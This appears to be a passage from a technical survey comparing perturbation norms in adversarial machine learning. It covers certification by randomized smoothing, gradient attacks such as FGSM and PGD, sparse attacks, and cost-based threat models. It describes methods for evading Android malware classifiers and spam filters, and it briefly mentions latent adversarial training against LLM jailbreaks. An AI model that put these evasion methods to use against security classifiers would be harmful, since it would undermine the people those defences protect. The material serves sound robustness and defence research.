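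Recent work on language models uses L2 in latent adversarial training, where the developer perturbs a model's hidden activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) and trains it to behave well anyway. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) justifies this on computational grounds, since activations are continuous, while text consists of discrete tokens that take a lot of computation to search over. Before language models of this kind existed, Szegedy and colleagues trained a digit classifier on attacked layer outputs and found attacks on the higher layers more useful than attacks on the input.

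*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a version that trains three language models not to leak information. At four depths in each model, the inner attack takes eight steps and keeps the perturbation within an L2 radius of 2.0. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes training against harmful completions. Its attack takes 16 steps with an L2 limit of 6.0, at the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and at three later layers. The limit of 6.0 isn't necessarily looser than 2.0, because activations can differ greatly in length between models and layers.

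Even for activations, rotation invariance is not a conclusive argument for L2. Rotating the activations makes no difference if the next layer's weights can absorb the rotation, but the axes matter for some operations that act on each number separately. A unit of change also has the same L2 size in every direction, although activations may vary a hundred times more in one direction than in another.

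### Certifying an L2 radius with random noise

Randomized smoothing provides what is probably the best argument for L2. It turns any classifier into a new one whose answer provably stays the same within some L2 distance of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the exact radius. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the input x and add independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every feature of each copy.
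2. Run the original classifier on all the copies and return the most common label.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower limit p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label. The limit holds with some chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.
4. If p is above one half, certify the radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

A share p of the area under a bell curve lies below Φ⁻¹(p), measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, if σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16. No perturbation with an L2 norm below 1.16 can change the smoothed classifier's answer, however the attacker divides it among the features.

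The L2 norm is relevant because Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies, and the guarantee depends only on the length of that move. Cohen and colleagues work out the worst case, in which the original classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. The probability of the label then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where Φ gives the share of the standard bell curve below a given point. In the example, a perturbation of length 1 lowers the probability from 99% to 63%, so the label keeps its majority. At length 1.16, the probability reaches 50% and the guarantee ends.

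They also show that nobody can certify a larger region from this information, because for any longer perturbation, some classifier would give the same probabilities at x but a different smoothed answer at the perturbed point. The certified region is exactly an L2 ball, so the choice of L2 follows from the noise. Changing the noise changes the shape of the region, and *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that uses asymmetric noise to certify regions longer in some directions than others.

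Gaussian noise is also close to the best choice for L2. *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness* (2020) compares it with the least noise that any randomized smoothing method could use, measuring noise by the expected largest change to a feature. The gap grows only with √(log d), where d is the number of features. That factor rises from about 2.8 for 3,072 features to 3.5 for 150,528.

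The guarantee has costs. It applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the original, and it needs many runs of the network for each input. The number of runs limits the radius too. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, then p is still only about 0.993 at 99.9% confidence, and with σ = 0.5 the radius can't exceed 1.23. More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report the following results, where certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least the given radius:

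| | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |
| Noise level σ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

An L2 radius of 1.0 allows changing one value by 255 brightness levels, 100 values by about 25 each, or 1,000 values by 8 each. Changing all 150,528 values by a single level has an L2 norm of 1.52, so it falls outside that radius.

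### Why the guarantee weakens in L∞

An L∞ change of size a can have an L2 norm as large as a√d, so a certificate of L2 radius R guarantees an L∞ radius of only R/√d. The radius of 1.16 becomes 0.021 for a CIFAR-10 image, or a little over five brightness levels, and 0.003 for a 224-by-224 colour image, or less than one level.

Certifying the common L∞ budget of 8/255 on such an image requires an L2 radius of about 12.2. If p is 0.99, σ must be about 5.2, which makes the standard deviation of the noise about five times the full range of a pixel. Probably no classifier could label an image that noisy correctly 99% of the time.

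The loss is smaller if the extra features come only from higher resolution. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears. Suppose someone enlarges a 56-by-56 image to 224 by 224 by copying each pixel 16 times. A classifier can average each block of 16, which cuts the noise by a factor of four, so σ and the L2 radius can both be four times as large. Dividing by √d, which is also four times as large, gives the same L∞ radius. But the guarantee shrinks when new features carry information that the noise would destroy.

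### L2 in current certification work

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, aim to certify that a detector will reject every successful attack within an L2 budget. They offer this as an alternative to randomized smoothing and Lipschitz networks, which they describe as the state of the art against L2 perturbations. Randomized smoothing is slow, and the design of Lipschitz networks limits how fast their scores can change but reduces accuracy. They also note that earlier researchers obtained state-of-the-art L∞ certificates by converting L2 ones, so although the conversion shrinks the certified radius, the alternatives were no better.

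A network's Lipschitz constant is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. This constant is fairly easy to bound in L2, because a layer can stretch an L2 length by at most the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which standard software can calculate. Multiplying these values across the layers gives a bound for the whole network, but the bound is often far too loose to use. Szegedy and colleagues give figures between 2.75 and 11 for the eight layers of AlexNet, and their product is about 790,000. Lipschitz networks avoid this problem by restricting the weights so that the constant is small, often 1.

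Zhang and colleagues use the network's Lipschitz constant, L, to detect attacks. An L2 change of ε can move the gap between two of the network's scores by at most √2 × L × ε. A perturbation that changes a correct label must use some of that movement to close the original gap, so the new label's lead must be smaller than √2 × L × ε. A detector that rejects every input with a lead smaller than this will therefore catch every successful attack of size ε or less.

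It will also reject many legitimate inputs. On a CIFAR-10 network with a constant of 1, the fully certified detector rejected 10.5% of clean images at ε = 0.1, 58.5% at 0.5, and 95% at 1.0. (The paper's discussion gives 35–41% for this detector at 0.5, but its table lists those figures under two approximate versions, which certify only some of the attacks.) The guarantee is real, but few people would use a system that rejects more than half of its legitimate inputs.

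They also tried an approximate detector with L∞ budgets on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. It rejected 80% of clean images at a budget of 1.5/255 and 90.5% at 2/255. They call these rates much higher than under L2 and give "purely norm-geometric" reasons for the difference. But those budgets allow L2 norms of up to 0.33 and 0.43, and on the same network the L2 version rejected 76% at a budget of 0.3 and 94% at 0.5. When the budgets are matched by largest L2 norm, the two versions do about equally badly, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer L2.

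### Attacks that transfer between models

Measuring perturbations in L2 can also reveal differences between attacks with the same L∞ budget. An attacker who can't inspect the target model may build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope they work on the target. *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* (2021) examines seven such attacks on ImageNet, using four substitutes and nine targets. Every attack had an L∞ budget of 16 brightness levels, and each ran until it fooled the substitute to about the same degree.

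The attacks with larger L2 norms generally transferred better. Ordinary projected gradient descent produced a root mean square change of about 7 levels, while two variants with momentum, which carry part of each step's direction into the next, reached about 12. Adding a term that rewarded larger L2 norms improved transfer for every attack. When the researchers instead stopped every attack at a root mean square change of 15 levels, nearly all transferred about equally well.

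The second experiment is better evidence than the third. With a limit of 16, a root mean square of 15 means that most values are at or near the limit, so the attacks can differ little except in the direction of each change. It is also unclear whether L2 itself matters. With L∞ fixed, pushing more values towards the limit will usually also raise L1 and the effective support, and *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm* acknowledges that other measures may be influential. Still, the results show fairly clearly that two attacks with the same L∞ budget can differ a lot in strength, and that reporting L2 as well would help to explain why.

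### Habit, allocation and real attackers

Researchers use L2 partly out of habit. Szegedy and colleagues adopted it without a comparison, and Carlini and Wagner say they attacked under L0, L2 and L∞ because most existing work used one of the three. But there are also mathematical reasons to use L2, since Gaussian noise certifies an L2 ball and the rotation argument supports using L2 for hidden activations.

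Another objection is that L2 doesn't show how an attacker distributed the change. An L2 of 0.33 on a CIFAR-10 image could be a change of 84 brightness levels to one value or of about 1.5 levels to all of them. A certificate benefits from this because a single number covers every distribution, but a report of an attack loses information. The report can easily make up for this by also giving L∞, since at least (L2/L∞)² features must have changed. In the transfer study, if each attack used its full L∞ budget, ordinary projected gradient descent changed at least 19% of the values and the momentum variants changed at least 56%.

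The lack of evidence about attackers is a more serious problem. The transfer experiments imitate an attacker with limited access, but researchers ran them on public models and chose the budgets themselves. Zhang and colleagues justify their focus on L2 by saying it "already covers many security-relevant adversarial threats", including stickers on traffic signs, perturbations in the frequency domain, and faint patches. The claim about frequencies is reasonable, because a perturbation has the same L2 norm whether it is described in pixels or in frequencies. But they offer no data on real attacks that use stickers or faint patches.

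A rough calculation suggests that stickers exceed even the largest L2 budget in their ImageNet tests, which is 1.0. Suppose a sticker covers 20 by 20 pixels of a 224-by-224 colour image, less than 1% of its area, and changes each of the 1,200 values by half the full range. The L2 norm of that change is about 17. To stay within the budget, the sticker could change each value by only about seven brightness levels out of 255. They make no claim about attacks that exceed the stated budget, which would include almost all sticker attacks.

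## The cases for L∞ and for the sparse norms L0 and L1

People who prefer L∞ or L0 argue mostly from the data and the attacker, and less from geometry. They choose L∞ because they think a model should ignore changes too small to matter in any single feature, however many features change. The argument for L0 is that some attackers can reach only a few features but can change those as much as they like. L1 often substitutes for L0, which is much harder to optimise.

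### Changes below a feature's precision

Goodfellow and colleagues argue for L∞ from the precision of the data. Digital images often store each brightness value in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range. If every entry of a perturbation is smaller than that, a classifier should not treat the altered image differently. They conclude that when the classes are well separated, the label should stay the same for any perturbation with an L∞ norm below ε, where ε is small enough for the sensor or file format to discard.

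An L2 limit can't enforce this rule. A limit large enough to allow a change of one brightness level in all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image also lets an attacker change a single value by 55 levels, far above the precision of the data.

Each change is negligible, but thousands of them can add up to a large change in a linear classifier's score, as in the earlier example with equal weights. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography" because the model responds to a faint signal that matches its weights even when much stronger signals are present. They argue that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to explain adversarial examples.

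The precision argument justifies only very small budgets. It does fit one example in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", which changes GoogLeNet's label for a photograph with an ε of 0.007, or about one brightness level after the network's rescaling. But the paper's experiments on handwritten digits use an ε of 0.25, or about 64 levels. The paper defends that budget by arguing that each pixel is essentially ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits easily. This may well be true, but it is a claim about human readers rather than the precision of the file.

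### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method, the best single L∞ step when the loss is linear, turns this argument into an attack. It computes

δ = ε × sign(∇J)

where J is the model's loss on the correct label and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the input. Each feature moves up by ε if raising it would increase the loss, and down by ε if lowering it would. For example, if the gradient is (0.3, −0.002, 0.04) and ε is 0.1, then the perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The second feature hardly affects the loss, but it moves as far as the others because moving it uses up none of their allowance.

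The method needs only one gradient calculation per image. With ε = 0.25, it raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits to 99.9%. With ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, it raised a neural network's error rate to 87.15%, and the network assigned an average probability of 96.6% to the wrong labels. Goodfellow and colleagues had rescaled the CIFAR-10 images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so an ε of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation, not a tenth of the brightness range.

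### Projected gradient descent

A single step can miss much stronger attacks when the loss is not linear. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use projected gradient descent instead. Under L∞ it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget, so that every feature is within ε of its original value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss and move every feature by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
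3. Return any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100, ε is 8 levels and α is 2, so the pixel must stay between 92 and 108. If it starts at 105 and the gradient keeps pushing it up, it moves to 107, then to 109, and projection brings it back to 108. Mądry and colleagues use sign steps because they make α easier to choose. Each step moves every feature by exactly α, whatever the size of the gradient, so seven steps of 2 levels can move a feature 14 levels without projection.

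They trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacks of this kind with a budget of 8 levels. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under the single-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent, and 45.8% under twenty steps. Testing it only with the single-step attack would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points.

The attack used in training matters even more. Networks trained on single-step attacks with large budgets learned to resist those examples but had no robustness to projected gradient descent.

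Mądry and colleagues also tested whether the attack's starting point matters. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found very similar final losses, although the perturbations were far apart. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do significantly better, so a network that resists projected gradient descent should resist all such attacks. The experiment is good evidence for this in the networks they tested, but it doesn't prove it, and they accept that rare, much stronger perturbations may exist.

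### Why L∞ became a standard benchmark setting

Mądry and colleagues give a fairly modest reason for choosing L∞, calling it a "natural notion" that earlier researchers had studied, and say that better measures of perceptual similarity are an important subject for future work. L∞ probably became common mostly because it is convenient. The sign step and the projection are both simple, and the budget is easy to interpret, since 8/255 means that no value changes by more than eight brightness levels.

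L∞ budgets also have a clear upper limit. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be robust. They mention this because an earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, which could only mean that the attack was too weak.

The best-known public comparison of defences is RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which covers more than 120 models. It ranks image classifiers under L∞ and L2 and tests them on common corruptions. It uses AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks, only some of which have access to the model's internals. Croce and colleagues report that AutoAttack improved on almost all the evaluations in the defences' original papers, so relying on the defenders' own attacks would have made many models look more robust than they were.

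For CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, RobustBench's package page lists a robust accuracy of 59.53% for a 2019 model by Carmon and colleagues. CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, an independent list with only three entries for this benchmark, gives 66.1% for a 2021 model and 70.7% and 71.1% for two models from 2023. These scores are real progress over the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, especially since they were measured with AutoAttack, a harder test than the twenty steps of projected gradient descent used then. But even the 71.1% model fails on more than a quarter of the images when each value can change by at most about 3% of its range.

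These scores can't be compared with RobustBench's L2 scores, because no L2 budget matches 8/255 in L∞. Researchers still commonly use both norms. For example, *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for detecting attacks under L∞ and L2, with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255.

### Attackers who can't change everything

The main objection to L∞ is that it lets the attacker change every feature at once. That is realistic for someone who submits an image file, but many attackers have less control. Someone who puts a sticker on a traffic sign can't alter the sky behind it, and someone who edits an app can add only features that don't break it.

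For these attackers, robust accuracy at 8/255 can be too low because it counts attacks that need small changes everywhere, which they can't make. It can also be too high, because it leaves out attacks they can carry out, such as placing a sticker, which may change a pixel by far more than eight levels.

L∞ is almost useless for yes/no features. Flipping a feature from 0 to 1 is a change of 1, so an attacker can flip no features with a budget below 1 and all of them with a budget of 1. L0 is much more informative because it counts the flips. L1 gives the same count and L2 gives its square root, so all three rank perturbations in the same order.

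### The saliency attack

Some attackers have access to only a few features. For others, each feature they change takes more effort or raises the risk of detection. In both cases, it is natural to limit the number of features changed.

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) built an early attack of this kind. It calculates how fast each network output changes with each input feature, then uses these rates to build a saliency map, which scores each feature by how much changing it would help the attacker. A feature gets a positive score only if raising it would increase the output for the label the attacker wants and decrease the total for all other labels. The attack changes the features with the best score, recalculates the map, and repeats until the network gives the wanted label or the attack reaches a limit on the number of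 changes.

Few single features pass both tests. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) explains that the attack therefore searches over pairs of pixels, in which one pixel can compensate for the other. A 28-by-28 image has 306,936 pairs, few enough to search, but a 224-by-224 colour image has more than 11 billion pairs of values.

Papernot and colleagues report a success rate of 97.10% on handwritten digits, where the attacker could start from any digit and choose any wrong label. On average, the attack changed 4.02% of the features, or about 32 of the 784 pixels. Fewer changes may have been enough, because the attack never reconsiders a pair of pixels after choosing it and can easily miss a smaller set that would work together.

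### Adding features to malware

The saliency attack suits malware better than images. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) adapts it to neural networks that classify Android apps as malicious or harmless. Each feature records whether the app has some property, such as using a particular system call or piece of hardware. The attacker wants to get a malicious app labeled as harmless while keeping it working.

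This requirement rules out most changes. An attacker can't half-add a feature, and removing one might break the app, so Grosse and colleagues allow only additions. They permit at most 20, all in the app's manifest, a file that declares what the app uses. At each step, the attack adds the permitted feature that most increases the network's score for "harmless". It stops when the label changes, it reaches the cap, or no remaining feature would help.

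The attack succeeded on up to 85% of malicious apps, depending on the network. Grosse and colleagues tried three defences. Reducing the number of features didn't help and sometimes made the attack easier. Distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities, helped only slightly. Retraining on attacked apps helped most of the networks, but how much it helped depended on how it was done.

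Whether adding 20 features is a small change depends on what it is compared with. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) gives the same dataset 545,333 features, with an average of 48 present in each app. Twenty additions are less than 0.004% of the possible features, but they would give the average app more than 40% more features than it had. A defender who counted features could find such an app suspicious.

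The example also shows that L0 alone isn't a complete threat model. An L0 budget of 20 would let the attacker remove 20 features instead of adding them, although removal could destroy the malware. A network can be defended against added features by ensuring that no weight can lower the malware score when a feature is present, but this would not protect it from an attacker who could safely remove features.

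### Why L0 is hard to optimise

Finding the fewest changes that fool a network means choosing which features to change as well as how far to move them. There are more than 10³⁰ ways to choose 11 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, so an attacker can't try them all. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Gradient descent doesn't help directly, because L0 has no useful gradient.

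Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count with a smooth approximation:

approximate L0 = sum over all features of δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

With their setting of σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.01 as 0.09, and a change of 0.001 as 0.001. Minimising this formula pulls small changes towards zero and barely affects large ones. The pull is about a thousand times as strong on a change of 0.03 as on a change of 0.5. L2, by contrast, shrinks large changes most.

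When Cinà and colleagues used the smooth formula without their other main step, thresholding, the attack changed every feature, most of them by tiny amounts. Thresholding removes these tiny changes by setting every change below a threshold to zero after each gradient step. The attack raises the threshold to remove more changes while the altered image still fools the network, and lowers it to recover when the image doesn't. It keeps the successful perturbation with the fewest changes.

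On four CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks, the median number of changed values ranged from 11 to 32 out of 3,072. On four ImageNet models it ranged from 3 to 23. The lowest CIFAR-10 median, 11, is for Carmon's 2019 model, apparently the one that scores 59.53% on RobustBench under L∞. These medians seem to include images the models already got wrong, which need no changes, so the medians for correctly classified images are probably somewhat higher.

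A weaker attack would have made Carmon's model look much more robust. The best of the faster rivals needed a median of 24 changes to fool it, more than twice as many as σ-zero. Another rival needed 16 but was far slower, taking 232 seconds per image on one ImageNet model, compared with 1.2 seconds for σ-zero. Even Cinà and colleagues' numbers are only upper limits on the smallest number of changes needed.

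### L1 as a substitute for L0

L1 is easier to optimise than L0 because it varies continuously with the perturbation. It also tends to produce exact zeros. An L1 penalty pulls every change towards zero with the same force, however small the change, while the pull of a squared L2 penalty fades as the change shrinks. Under L1, a feature therefore returns exactly to its original value if changing it improves the objective by less than it adds to the penalty.

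Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, use this in an elastic-net attack, which combines the two penalties. It minimises

c × f(x′) + β × ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

where f measures how far the network is from giving the wanted label, and β sets the strength of the L1 penalty. With β = 0, this is Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. After each gradient step, the attack shrinks every change by β and sets any change smaller than β to zero. If β were 0.01, for example, changes of 0.05, −0.03 and 0.004 would become 0.04, −0.02 and 0.

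The shrinking step is necessary. Chen and colleagues also tried adding the L1 penalty to Carlini and Wagner's original tanh-based method, which has no shrinking step. On handwritten digits, increasing β from 0 to 0.01 lowered the average L1 norm only from 22.5 to 22.3. With the shrinking step, the same increase lowered it from 22.6 to 13.6.

They also compared attacks that minimise different norms. All the attacks in the next table succeeded on every image. The last column gives the effective support, calculated from the average norms, so it shows only roughly how many values the change was spread over.

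| Data and attack | L1 | L2 | L∞ | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, repeated sign steps (L∞) | 33.3 | 0.68 | 0.018 | 2,400 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner (L2) | 13.6 | 0.39 | 0.044 | 1,200 |
| CIFAR-10, elastic-net (L1) | 6.1 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 98 |
| ImageNet, repeated sign steps (L∞) | 864 | 2.08 | 0.010 | 173,000 |
| ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner (L2) | 232 | 0.71 | 0.030 | 108,000 |
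| ImageNet, elastic-net (L1) | 41 | 1.60 | 0.29 | 650 |

Each attack has the smallest value in the norm it minimises. The L2 attack lies between the other two in shape but is much closer to the L∞ attack. Minimising L2 on these networks gave many small changes, spread over roughly 40% of the values, as one would expect if the networks' gradients were spread over many values.

Chen and colleagues conclude that L2 and L∞ are "insufficient for evaluating the robustness of neural networks", because the elastic-net attack succeeds despite its large L2 and L∞ norms. The conclusion is reasonable if it means that testing with small L2 perturbations reveals little about robustness to sparse attacks. But the elastic-net examples have an average L2 norm of 0.61 on CIFAR-10, so a model that was truly robust up to an L2 norm of 1 would resist most of them.

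They also argue for L1 because its attacks worked better on a model the attacker hadn't seen. They built attacks on an ordinary digit classifier and tried them on another defended by distillation. At its best setting, the elastic-net attack succeeded nearly 99% of the time, compared with nearly 88% for Carlini and Wagner's. That is a useful advantage, but it comes from one dataset and one defence.

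L1 is only a rough substitute for L0. On the same four CIFAR-10 models, Cinà and colleagues found that the elastic-net attack changed a median of 90 to 800 values, while σ-zero changed 11 to 32. One change of 0.8 has the same L1 norm as eight changes of 0.1, so an L1 attacker has no reason to prefer it, but an L0 attacker does because it changes one feature instead of eight. The elastic-net attack also has an L2 penalty, which favours the eight smaller changes.

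### Projected gradient descent under L1

With a fixed L1 budget, the steepest step puts the whole budget on the feature with the largest gradient, but that feature may have little room to move. Suppose the budget is 10 and the feature is at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack that ignores the scale raises the feature by 10, and clipping it back to 1 leaves a change of 0.1, which is 1% of the budget.

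*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows that earlier L1 versions of projected gradient descent were weaker than they should have been because they did not account for the L1 budget and the legal range of each feature together. Under a linear approximation, the best step moves the feature with the largest gradient to the end of its range, then the feature with the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out. If the features have half their range available on average, a budget of 10 can move about 20 of them to their limits.

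Their attack, L1-APGD, projects exactly onto the set of perturbations that meet both conditions and adjusts its step size as it runs. It showed that earlier papers had overestimated their models' robustness to L1 attacks. They also used it for adversarial training, and the resulting model had the best L1 robustness at the time. (This is one of the attacks that Shirian and colleagues later ran with a cap on each feature.)

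### Large changes to a few features

The main objection to L0 is that it does not limit how far a chosen feature can move. An attacker with an L0 budget of one can turn a black pixel white in the middle of a dark photograph, and a viewer might notice. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, say that attacks that limit only the number of changes are often visible for this reason. Later attacks therefore allow more changes but limit the size of each one.

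The simplest solution is to combine an L0 budget with a cap on how much each feature can change. Without a cap, changing 11 features can give an L2 norm of up to √11, or about 3.3, far above the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5. An attacker who stays within that budget and changes all 11 equally can move each by only 0.15, or about 38 brightness levels. A model can therefore do well on the L2 benchmark and still fail when a few pixels change completely.

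Heshmati and colleagues penalise the largest change instead of capping it, so nobody has to choose a threshold for each image. The penalty is convenient for finding inconspicuous attacks, but a fixed cap is better for testing a defence. With a penalty, the largest allowed change varies from image to image, so it is harder to say how large a change the model has withstood.

They also argue that an image attack should count pixels rather than colour values, because changing one colour value alters the pixel. The 11 values that σ-zero changed could belong to 11 pixels or to as few as four. Their method can also count overlapping groups of neighbouring pixels, which encourages the attack to change connected regions. A connected region is closer to a physical object such as a sticker, whereas scattered single pixels would be very hard to produce in front of a camera.

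A cap on the size of each change isn't always appropriate. Malware authors don't need their changes to be invisible to a person, and a flag can only go from 0 to 1, so a cap below 1 would rule out every attack they could really make.

### Which attackers can make which changes

The best measure depends on what the attacker controls and what would give them away.

| Attacker | Changes available | Suitable limit |
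|---|---|---|
| Submits an altered image file and wants nobody to notice | Every pixel, by a little | L∞ |
| Puts a sticker on a traffic sign | One patch of pixels, by a lot | The patch's size and the places it can go |
| Adds entries to a malicious app | A few flags, from 0 to 1 only | L0, with additions only |
| Has a fixed total amount of change to spend | Any feature, at the same price per unit | L1, with range limits |

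L2 isn't the obvious choice for any of these attackers. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 budget of 0.5 lets the first attacker change every value by about 2.3 brightness levels, which is probably stricter than necessary to keep the change hidden. That budget also rules out almost every sticker, and a budget large enough to allow a sticker would let the first attacker make changes that anyone could see.

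An attacker who controls the whole file can also choose between spreading a faint pattern over the image and altering a dozen pixels completely. If they don't mind a few odd-looking pixels, they will use whichever works. A defender who expects this attacker should test many small changes and a few large ones separately, because a good score on one test is weak evidence of a good score on the other.

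All four rows also assume that the features an attacker can reach are equally easy to change. This is roughly true of pixels in a file but much less true of entries in an app, where one addition may be harmless and another may require a permission the user has to approve.

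## The case for measuring attacker cost and validity instead

Some researchers would stop assuming that all features are equally easy to change. Instead of using a norm, they would measure what each change costs the attacker and check whether the altered input could exist. This idea is older than the attacks on neural networks, but Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, say that researchers largely abandoned attacker costs after Szegedy and colleagues' work on images. They want to bring costs back for tabular data, meaning records with columns such as income, age and marital status.

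### Lowd and Meek's cost function

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, studied a spammer who wants to get an email past a filter. The spammer starts from the email that would sell the product best, and each change makes it less effective. Their definition allows any cost function that gives every altered email a non-negative number, but they mostly analyse this one:

cost = a₁|δ₁| + a₂|δ₂| + … + aₙ|δₙ|

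Lowd and Meek informally describe aᵢ as the cost of changing feature i by one unit. For example, removing the product's name would probably cost the spammer more than removing another word. The formula is a weighted L1 norm, which becomes ordinary L1 if every aᵢ is 1. Weighted L1 is therefore a special case of attacker cost.

The cheapest attack on a linear classifier changes the feature with the highest ratio of absolute weight to cost per unit, |wᵢ|/aᵢ, because each dollar spent there moves the score furthest. Under ordinary L1, the smallest attack changes the feature with the largest absolute weight. Suppose a feature of weight 4 costs $10 per unit to change and a feature of weight 1 costs $1 per unit. The ratios are 0.4 and 1, so the attacker changes the second feature. Moving the score by 2 this way costs $2, compared with $5 using the first feature.

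Lowd and Meek also tested whether a spammer could find cheap attacks without seeing inside the filter. They trained two linear filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages, then simulated a spammer who sends test emails and sees which ones the filter blocks. Each word added or disguised cost one unit. With a dictionary of 23,000 words to choose from, the median attack changed 23 words for one filter and 10 for the other. More than half the attacks cost at most 17% more than the cheapest possible, and none cost over 50% more. (These figures leave out the 16% and 28% of runs in which the spammer never found a feature that affected the label.)

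The cost function doesn't count test emails. For the filter that took a median of 23 changed words to evade, the attack also needed a median of 261,000 test emails. Limiting the spammer to the 1,000 most common words reduced the tests to 25,000 but raised the median number of changed words to 34. A spammer who pays for each test email might well prefer the shorter word list, even though the cost function assigns its attacks a higher cost.

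### A loan applicant with three features

Suppose a lender uses a linear model with three features and approves applicants with positive scores:

- The purpose flag is 1 for home improvement and 0 for a holiday, with a weight of 2.
- Income, in units of $20,000, has a weight of 3.
- Age, in units of ten years, has a weight of 6.

An applicant who gave "holiday" as their purpose has a score of −1.96. They can change the stated purpose for almost nothing, can raise their income only at a cost, and can't change their age. For home-loan data, Kireev and colleagues price simple changes to the application, such as the type of contract, at $0.10, and each extra dollar of income at $1. The table uses those two prices.

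| Attack | Purpose flag | Income | Age | L2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L2, any change allowed | +0.08 | +$2,400 | +2.4 years | 0.28 | Impossible |
| Smallest L2, possible changes only | 0 | +$13,067 | 0 | 0.65 | $13,067 |
| Cheapest | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $0.10 |

The weights have an L2 norm of 7, so the smallest L2 attack has size 1.96/7 = 0.28. No applicant could carry it out, because it sets a yes/no flag to 0.08 and gets almost three quarters of its effect from making the applicant older. Ruling out impossible changes solves that problem, but L2 still ranks a $13,067 change as smaller than a ten-cent one. **A lender who tested only possible changes, with an L2 budget of 0.5, would find no attack and count this rejection as robust, although the applicant can reverse it for ten cents.** (The L2 figures also depend on the units for income and age, which the next section discusses.)

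Lowd and Meek's ratio is highest for the right feature here. Changing the purpose moves the score by 20 points per dollar, while raising income moves it by 0.00015. But the applicant can change the purpose only once, so if the score had been −2.5, they would also have had to raise their income by about $3,333.

### Small perturbations without a realistic attacker

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object to small-norm attacks on images as well. They argue that papers on defences have mostly studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern".

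One example is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to evade software that recognises copyrighted video. Pirates do this by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and viewers accept the result as long as they can enjoy the fight. The altered video doesn't have to look identical, so an L∞ limit of eight brightness levels would exclude the attacks that pirates use.

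Gilmer and colleagues therefore classify attackers by what the altered input has to achieve. Small-norm limits fit an attacker who must make undetectable changes to a given input. The pirate only has to preserve the content. Someone hiding a voice-assistant command in a television advertisement can use any recording that sounds innocent, and a malware author can write any program that still does its job. Other attackers can submit anything.

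They ask researchers who claim a security purpose to give at least one convincing example of an attacker bound by the rules those researchers set. They exempt an earlier paper on spam because it gave a realistic justification for its L0 limit, so they don't object to norms as such. They also accept that there are reasons other than security to study small perturbations.

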